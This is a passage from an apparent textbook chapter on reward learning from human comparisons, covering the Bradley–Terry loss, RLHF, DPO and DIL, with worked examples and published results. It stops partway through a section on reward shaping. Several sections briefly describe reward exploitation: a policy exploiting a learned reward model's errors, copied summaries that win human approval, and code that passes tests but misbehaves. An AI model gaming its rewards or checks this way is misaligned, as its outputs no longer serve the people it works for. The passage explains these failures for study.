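When the teacher chooses between two options, A and B, the denominator of the Boltzmann choice rule has just two terms:

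$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R(A) - R(B))}} = \sigma\big(\beta(R(A) - R(B))\big)$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers A, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the *logistic function*. The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta R(A)}$. The formula is Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons. In the three-route example, routes 1 and 2 are worth 2 and 1, so a teacher with $\beta = 1$ prefers route 1 with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

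If the comparisons are independent given the reward function, the probability of the whole set is the product of such terms. The learner looks for the reward function that makes this product largest. Taking the negative logarithm gives the *Bradley–Terry loss*, which the learner minimises:

$$L(R) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta(R(y_i^+) - R(y_i^-))\big)$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the option the teacher preferred in comparison $i$, and $y_i^-$ is the other. Suppose the teacher prefers route 1 to route 2 in 73 comparisons out of 100. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when route 1's reward exceeds route 2's by $\log(73/27) = 0.99$. If the teacher prefers route 1 all 100 times, a bigger gap always gives a lower loss, so the estimate grows without limit unless the developers penalise large rewards or stop training early.

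Comparisons don't determine the zero point or the scale of the reward. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore usually set $\beta = 1$ and choose the zero by convention. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their reward model so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average.

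Inferring a reward from comparisons takes much less computation than inferring one from demonstrations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a decision problem for every candidate reward, but the Bradley–Terry loss only requires adding up the rewards along two stored trajectories. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied this to Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a network to extract features from the demonstrations, froze all but its last layer, and used comparisons between demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over that layer's weights. They then sampled 100,000 reward functions from this distribution in five minutes on a laptop.

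### Optimising the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback puts the loss to work in three steps:

1. Sample answers from an existing policy and ask people which of each pair is better.
2. Train a reward model on their choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Developers can then sample answers from the new policy and repeat the process. For a prompt $x$, the third step is

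$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \alpha\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this step. Many papers write $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which has nothing to do with the teacher's reliability.

The best policy has a simple formula. Leaving out $x$, define

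$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \alpha \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \alpha \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, the penalty is a constant minus the entropy, and $\pi^*$ is the soft-optimal policy again.

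For example, suppose the reference policy is the clone of the delivery teacher, which picks the three routes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With $\alpha = 1$ and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the formula multiplies these by 7.39, 2.72 and 1. After normalising, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the average reward rises from 1.58 to 1.85. A learner that optimised the reward with an entropy weight of 0.5 and no reference policy would end up with the same probabilities, because the clone already reflects the teacher's preferences and the reward model applies them a second time.

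Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy, so that the policy doesn't collapse to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are more trustworthy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the reference policy to keep it coherent and on topic, so part of the learner's objective came from the reference policy and not from the teacher's judgements.

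The penalty can be strong. If one answer is a billion times less likely than another under the reference policy, its score must be about $21\alpha$ higher for the two to become equally likely. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

The formula describes the best policy, but there are far too many possible answers to compute $Z$. Developers therefore usually approach the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update. To check how close this came, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many texts from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\alpha}$. After training on two million texts, the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. They could only run this check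 for small departures from the reference policy, because larger ones would have needed too many samples.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Early experiments used small problems or hand-chosen features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with neural networks on much harder tasks, and researchers now often cite their paper as the origin of RLHF.

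The teachers were mostly contractors who had read a short description of the task. They watched two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or click "can't tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The learner kept training while the contractors worked, and the researchers kept updating the reward model with the new comparisons.

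Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model. If one clip is worth 10 more than the other, the model gives the teacher about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing the worse clip, so a single careless click adds 10 to the loss. But people sometimes slip however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) + 0.05$$

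The same careless click now adds only 3 to the loss. For routes 1 and 2, the allowance lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each, and on seven Atari games, with 5,500 for each. They hid the tasks' built-in rewards from the learner and used them only to measure its success. In other tests, a program replaced the people and always picked the clip with the higher built-in reward.

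With 700 comparisons, learners nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. A human comparison was usually at least half as useful as one from the program, and on some tasks just as useful. People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, because they had been asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. With human comparisons, it did not get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the driving game Enduro, the learner did better with human comparisons than with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Each result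 with human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", collecting all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training gave much worse results. One agent trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early comparisons do not cover, where the reward model can be badly wrong.

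### From clips to text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. One task was to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four continuations instead of comparing pairs, so the choice rule had four terms in its denominator. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model 88% of the time for cheerful continuations and 86% of the time for descriptive ones.

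The summarising results were harder to interpret. After 60,000 choices, people preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the posters 96% of the time. But 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% in its summaries of news articles, were copied word for word from the source. The researchers had told people to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. They concluded that people had rewarded something other than the quality they had wanted the model to learn.

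Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with the people making the comparisons. They trained these labellers, answered their questions and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using 64,832 comparisons, produced summaries that people preferred to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the Reddit authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference for models trained on comparisons by about five points.

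### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Comparing two hopeless attempts gives the learner little information. If a player moves at random and never reaches the first key, comparing its clips cannot teach it to fetch the key. Comparisons are also slow, since each gives at most one bit of information and a person can make several hundred an hour. Developers therefore usually start with demonstrations, until the learner's attempts differ in interesting ways, and then use comparisons to improve it. The information-gain results described earlier suggest the same order.

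Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games. An expert games tester recorded three to nine demonstrations of each game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. They then collected up to 6,800 comparisons of the policy's clips per game and continued training the policy by reinforcement learning on a reward model. In some runs they also created comparisons automatically, by assuming that any clip of the tester was better than a clip of the policy after the initial imitation. In most of the experiments, a program made the other comparisons. The table gives scores for five of the games, with 6,800 comparisons from the program. The runs in the last column also used the automatic comparisons.

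| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |

In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, agents made some progress with demonstrations and none without them. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the tester played the game poorly. Adding comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and using demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons still fell well short of the tester in several games.

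The best-known example in language modelling is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and trained it in the same order:

- About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
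- For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to these with the Bradley–Terry loss.
- They trained the policy on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels, using the reward model and a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model.

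People preferred the final model's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, and to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-size GPT-3. The reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some next-token training on GPT-3's original data greatly reduced this decline.

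*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) offers one explanation for why the comparison stage helps so much. It describes RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning in a known environment, since an action only adds a token to the text. The learner can therefore practise on its own answers, and Sun argues that this prevents the compounding errors of cloning. But Foster and colleagues showed that a clone's errors need not grow with the length of the task if one network handles every step, which makes this explanation less convincing for language models.

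Stiennon and colleagues offer an explanation that depends less on compounding errors. The log loss used in cloning doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones. Comparisons show which differences matter to the teacher.

### Rewards that a program can check

If a maths problem has a known answer, or a piece of code comes with tests, a program can check each attempt and give it a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody has to infer a teacher's preference, but the optimisation step stays the same. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^4 \approx 55$ before normalisation, and the success rate rises to 93%. The relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change, so training doesn't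 favour a clear solution over a barely readable one.

By 2025, large developers were using both learned reward models and rule-based rewards. In its report on the R1 models that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training one version on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards alone, because a policy might exploit the errors of a learned reward model. For the final version, it used rules for reasoning tasks and a learned reward model for general prompts. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models described a similar mixture. Learned reward models were most useful where no program could recognise a good answer.

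A checker is a hand-written reward, so it has the same problem as the flowerbed example. Code can pass every test and still do something its author would hate, if nobody thought to test for it.

### What the comparison model assumes

Fitting a reward model to comparisons recovers a teacher's preferences only under certain assumptions:

- *The teacher sees everything that matters.* The original robot tasks penalised the use of strong motor forces. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because people can't see motor forces in a video, and so could not have expressed a preference about them. The damage can be much worse when the hidden information is important.
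- *All the answers come from one fixed reward function.* Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they shared the same preferences and every comparison was equally hard, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But contractors with different tastes could produce the same level of agreement, and the loss would average their tastes together. The instructions changed too, since the contractors put helpfulness first when making training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.
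- *The teacher is choosing only between the two options shown.* In Ibarz and colleagues' tests with human judges, people preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They were probably choosing how they wanted the player to develop, but the training treated their choice as a preference for the clip itself. The resulting rewards trapped the player in repetitive, pointless behaviour.
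- *β is the same for every comparison.* Suppose that, in both cooking and tax law, the better answer is worth 2 more than the worse one. If the teacher's $\beta$ is 1 for cooking but 0.2 for tax law, a reward model fitted with $\beta = 1$ learns a difference of 2 for cooking and only 0.4 for tax law. With $\alpha = 1$, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 for cooking and 1.5 for tax law. The learner improves least on the subject that the teacher finds hardest to judge.

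Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers does not solve the last problem, because it assumes the same rate of slips in every comparison.

Rating answers one at a time removes the assumption that a teacher's choice between two answers doesn't depend on what other options they have in mind. But it adds the assumption that a score of 4 means the same thing on different days and to different teachers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores. Even perfectly consistent scores may not help much. When Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on the true total reward of each clip, they got much worse results on the robot tasks than with comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

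Approval signals, such as +1 and −1, depend on what the teacher expected. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two methods that use these signals differently. TAMER treats a signal as the value of the action itself, including its later consequences. COACH treats it as the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the learner would usually do.

Suppose turning left at a junction has a value of 3, and a robot's usual behaviour there has an average value of 1. A teacher who judges by advantage, the difference between the two, gives a signal of +2 for turning left. Once the robot always turns left, its usual behaviour also has a value of 3, so the same turn gets a signal of 0. A robot trained to treat the signal as the value of the turn would then estimate that value as 0, and might stop turning left.

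## Learning a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model

In the optimisation stage of RLHF, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\alpha}$ and then normalised. Inverting this formula turns any policy into a reward under which that policy is best. Developers can therefore fit a policy directly to the teacher's comparisons, inferring the reward and optimising it in one step.

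### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method, DPO, on this idea. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \alpha \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)$$

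This loss contains only probabilities that language models already compute. Training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

In the three-route example, the reference policy was the clone, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The teacher's comparisons imply rewards one point apart. With $\alpha = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the same policy the two-stage method reached. The implied rewards, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, are 0.26, −0.74 and −1.74. These are the true rewards minus $\log Z$, which is 1.74.

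Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written as $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so using this form loses no generality. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, which is not true of a real network.

A training step on one pair raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, although both probabilities can fall. The step is scaled by a weight, which is larger the worse the current policy ranks the pair. At the start, every implied reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 if the preferred answer's implied reward is 3 points higher than the other's, and rises to 0.95 if it is 3 points lower. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

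### Beside the clone's reward

A cloned policy $\pi$ is optimal for the implied reward $\alpha \log \pi$ with an entropy bonus, and a DPO policy is optimal for the implied reward $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, the two rewards differ only by a constant.

Otherwise the two formulas can rank answers differently. Suppose training on comparisons lowers a language model's probability of a vague answer from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises its probability of a precise answer from 0.0002 to 0.0004. With $\alpha = 1$, the clone's formula still puts the vague answer 5.5 points ahead because it is far more probable. DPO's formula uses the ratio of the new probability to the old, so it puts the precise answer 1.4 points ahead. This ratio isolates what the comparisons changed, whereas the raw probabilities also reflect the rest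 of the training data, including how common a phrase is.

Like the clone's reward, DPO's can be computed for any policy, even one trained on random clicks. It is evidence about the teacher's preferences only to the extent that the comparisons reflect them. For a prompt unlike any the teacher judged, the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's reflects how the network generalised.

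### Is RLHF a form of imitation?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that two-stage preference training is imitation of the answers people chose. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Define a policy by reweighting the reference policy, $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}/Z$.
2. Clone the chosen answers with it, by minimising $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{chosen}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$. Apart from a constant, the loss on each chosen answer is $-r(y^+) + \log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$.
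3. In each comparison, replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by an even mix of the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss becomes $-r(y^+) + \log\big(\tfrac12 e^{r(y^+)} + \tfrac12 e^{r(y^-)}\big)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss minus $\log 2$.
4. Train the final policy to minimise $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}/Z)$. This is the same problem as maximising the reward with a KL penalty.

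Step 4 is exact, by the same identity that gave the optimum. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF with $\alpha = 1$ ends at the distribution of the chosen answers, but this also requires step 3 to be harmless, and a small example shows that it isn't.

Suppose the reference policy picks the three routes equally often, and the teacher, with $\beta = 1$, judges each pair of different routes equally often. The table compares exact cloning of the chosen routes with the usual two-stage method, with route 3's reward set to zero.

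| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chosen routes | 0.537 | 0.333 | 0.129 |
| Reward from cloning the chosen routes | 1.42 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Reward from the Bradley–Terry loss | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy from the Bradley–Terry reward, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, cloning the winners does not recover the teacher's rewards, even with unlimited data. This is because step 3 replaces the single fixed reference policy with a different one for each comparison, and each of these contains the answer that the loss is supposed to explain.

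How often each route is chosen also depends on which pairs the teacher sees. If ten of the twelve comparisons are between routes 2 and 3, route 2 makes up 63% of the chosen routes, and a perfect imitator of those choices would usually take it. The Bradley–Terry rewards would still be 2, 1 and 0.

The equivalence does hold in a narrower sense. Fitting a reward model is exactly behavioural cloning of the teacher as a judge, because the loss trains the model to predict which of two answers the teacher will pick.

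RLHF also imitates the chosen answers when the rejected ones are independent samples from the reference policy, as when developers pair human-written answers with the model's own. The Bradley–Terry loss then recovers $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and optimising that reward with $\alpha = 1$ gives $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. SPIN is a method that uses such pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the average training update in a linear version of SPIN is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning.

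### Forward and reverse KL

Steps 2 and 4 of the argument use the KL divergence in opposite directions. If $p$ is the target and $\pi$ the learner, the *forward* KL, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over what the target does and is large when the learner neglects something the target often does. The *reverse* KL, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, averages over what the learner does and is large when the learner often does something the target rarely does.

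Suppose a pond lies straight ahead of the delivery robot. The teacher passes it on the left on 49.5% of trips and on the right on 49.5%, and drives into it on 1%. The robot has a crude controller that can produce only two policies:

| Policy | Left | Pond | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Focused | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

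Minimising the forward KL selects the spread policy, which puts the robot in the pond on a third of its trips. Minimising the reverse KL selects the focused policy, which keeps the robot dry but almost never takes the right-hand path. If the controller could reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly, both divergences would be zero at the teacher's policy, so minimising either one would select it.

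Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers minimises the forward KL, and the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF minimises the reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues say that the two methods should reach the same optimum only with complete data and unlimited computation. In practice, fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the data, including its weaker answers, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on answers that score well.

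Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also ignores the rejected ones, and the three-route case shows that this matters even for a learner that can represent any policy. With equal reference probabilities, the average reward starts at 1. Cloning the chosen routes raises it to 1.41, while RLHF raises it to 1.58 with $\alpha = 1$ or 1.85 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning a six-billion-parameter model on the summaries people had chosen did not significantly improve it.

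### Imitating the chosen answers directly

Xiao and colleagues also turned their argument into a training method, *direct imitation learning* (DIL), which drops the Bradley–Terry model. It aims to minimise $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{chosen}})$, which is the same as RLHF with $\alpha = 1$ and the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They estimate that ratio with the policy itself, as DPO does. The default loss for one comparison is

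$$\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2 - \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}$$

The squared term should average over samples from the reference policy, but the researchers use rejected answers instead. They say this suits the aim of making rejected answers less likely and works well in practice. However, the substitution changes what the method imitates. In the three-route case, route 1 makes up 54% of the chosen routes, 33% of the reference policy's and 13% of the rejected ones, so the loss pulls route 1's ratio towards 4.2 (54/13) instead of 1.6 (54/33).

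In their main experiment, they fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons. The table gives Llama 3's percentage scores on six standard tests. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | DIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 31.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 46.2 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
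| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 41.3 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 60.2 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 |

Among eight preference-training methods and the starting model, DIL scored highest on all six tests with Llama 3 and on four of the six with Mistral. Several of the margins are well under one point. On school maths with Mistral, DIL scored 32.2 and another method, KTO, scored 36.6.

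The researchers also trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on human comparisons and used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 chose DIL's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 60.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO's. For dialogue, the figures were 65.0% and 59.4%. None of these tests included RLHF with a separate reward model, so they show only how DIL compares with other merged methods.

Maths scores plausibly drop under DPO and SimPO because training can make the chosen answers less probable. DPO's loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the probability of the chosen answer while cutting the rejected one to a twentieth lowers the loss exactly as much as making the chosen answer ten times as likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. During training on Mistral, the chosen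 answers became steadily less probable under DPO and SimPO, and the decline was smallest under DIL.

### What the two reductions explain

The cloning theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describes imitation as preference inference, but it is informative only when something restricts the candidate rewards.

Describing preference training as imitation is most useful for the optimisation stage. The reward model and the choice of $\alpha$ fix the target distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}/Z$ before reinforcement learning starts. When the language model cannot match that distribution, the direction of the KL divergence predicts how it will fall short. The description is much less useful for understanding the teacher. A learner trained to predict a judge's choices learns the judge's consistent mistakes along with their preferences.

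### When a separate reward model helps

In the original tests, DPO looked both simpler and better than RLHF with PPO. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Later work has tried to establish when this advantage should hold.

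Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. DPO fits the policy to the teacher's comparisons in one forward-KL step, while RLHF fits a reward model by forward KL and then the policy by reverse KL. The reward model cannot add information about the teacher, yet RLHF with fresh samples has tended to do better in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons of the two methods.

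One possible reason is that the policy is too limited to express the teacher's rewards. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case with three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C.

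DPO raises $\theta$ so that A beats C as often as the teacher says it should, and this pushes down B, the best answer. A separate reward model does not depend on $\theta$, so it can learn from the few comparisons involving B that B is best. Reinforcement learning then finds the best $\theta$ for those rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large $\alpha$, and it also happens with $\alpha = 1$:

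| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO ends up with a worse policy than the one it started from, even though the comparisons are unlimited and their only errors are those of a Boltzmann teacher. The researchers propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy doesn't have to account for every comparison by itself. In their language-model tests, it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

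The reward model can be the weaker part instead. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins with unlimited data, scoring each by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
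| **Policy cannot** | Two stages at least as good | Either may win |

Experiments on GPT-2 Large tested the unequal cases, using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains. Two-stage training did better than DPO when the reward was exact but half the policy's layers were frozen, and worse when the reward model was weak and the whole policy was trainable.

Shi and colleagues use this to explain DPO's early win over PPO, whose reward model was a small network trained for only three passes through the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rafailov and colleagues also trained PPO on the true reward in a test of writing positive film reviews. DPO still achieved more reward for the same departure from the reference policy, so PPO was probably not finding the optimum.

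A policy usually has a harder job than a reward model that uses the same network. The reward model scores a finished answer, while the policy has to get the probability of the first token right, which depends on the value of every way the answer could continue. The policy's probabilities therefore mix reward with future value, which is also why a clone's reward depends on its environment.

As a result, DPO can need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task where only $k$ out of $d$ features matter to the teacher. With $n$ comparisons, a separate reward model's error falls as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's falls no faster than $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about 345 comparisons to reach the same error that DPO reaches with at least 1,000, ignoring constant factors. When they trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model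 outperformed DPO's implied reward as the number of comparisons fell.

Swamy and colleagues reach a similar explanation by eliminating others. They found evidence that the two-stage method's advantage does not come solely from staying closer to the reference policy, from easier computation with fresh samples, or from the wider range of data a reward model can use. The hypothesis that held up best is that good answers are often easier to recognise than to write. When that is so, training finds a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for such models.

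There is less evidence outside language modelling. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) tested a single-stage preference method on simulated navigation and movement tasks. It did well on two of the movement tasks but much worse on a walking robot with 729 possible actions, and in navigation when good demonstrations were scarce. They did not compare it with a separate reward model.

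Some newer methods use DPO's implied reward only as an intermediate step. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, give a language model written feedback on its failed attempts, such as a compiler error. They use the implied reward to train the version of the model that sees this feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, then train the version without feedback to match it by minimising reverse KL. Because each attempt has its own feedback, it also has its own $Z$, which no longer cancels between a success and a failure, so they replace $Z$ with a running average.

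The method beat plain reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards on scientific reasoning and code. Plain reinforcement learning remained the most effective on difficult maths and when training began from a model without prior fine-tuning.

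## What demonstrations and comparisons cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models both improve with more data, but only up to a limit. Two reward functions can imply exactly the same behaviour from the teacher, in which case no number of demonstrations is enough to distinguish them. Whether this matters depends on how the learner uses the reward.

### The feasible reward set

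The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the teacher's policy is optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate Ng and Russell's description of the set as a formula. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, every member has the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - A(s,a)$$

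$V$ can be any function of the state. $A$ measures how much the teacher would lose by taking an action. It is zero for actions the teacher takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. In the flowerbed example, $V$ at the depot is 2 and $A$ for the short cut is $w - 3$, and the teacher's trip shows only that this $A$ is not negative.

The demonstrations therefore do not determine how bad the rejected options are, or how much of an action's value comes from the action itself and how much from what follows it. $V$ controls the division between the action and what follows.

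### Constants, scale and shaping

Three changes to a reward are especially hard to detect.

*Adding a constant.* If every trajectory has the same length, adding 2 to the reward at each step raises all returns equally, so preferences between trajectories stay the same. If lengths vary, the constant can change those preferences. Adding 2 points a minute to the delivery robot's reward raises the return of the eight-minute pavement trip from 2 to 18 and that of a twenty-minute detour from −10 to 30, so the detour becomes the best route.

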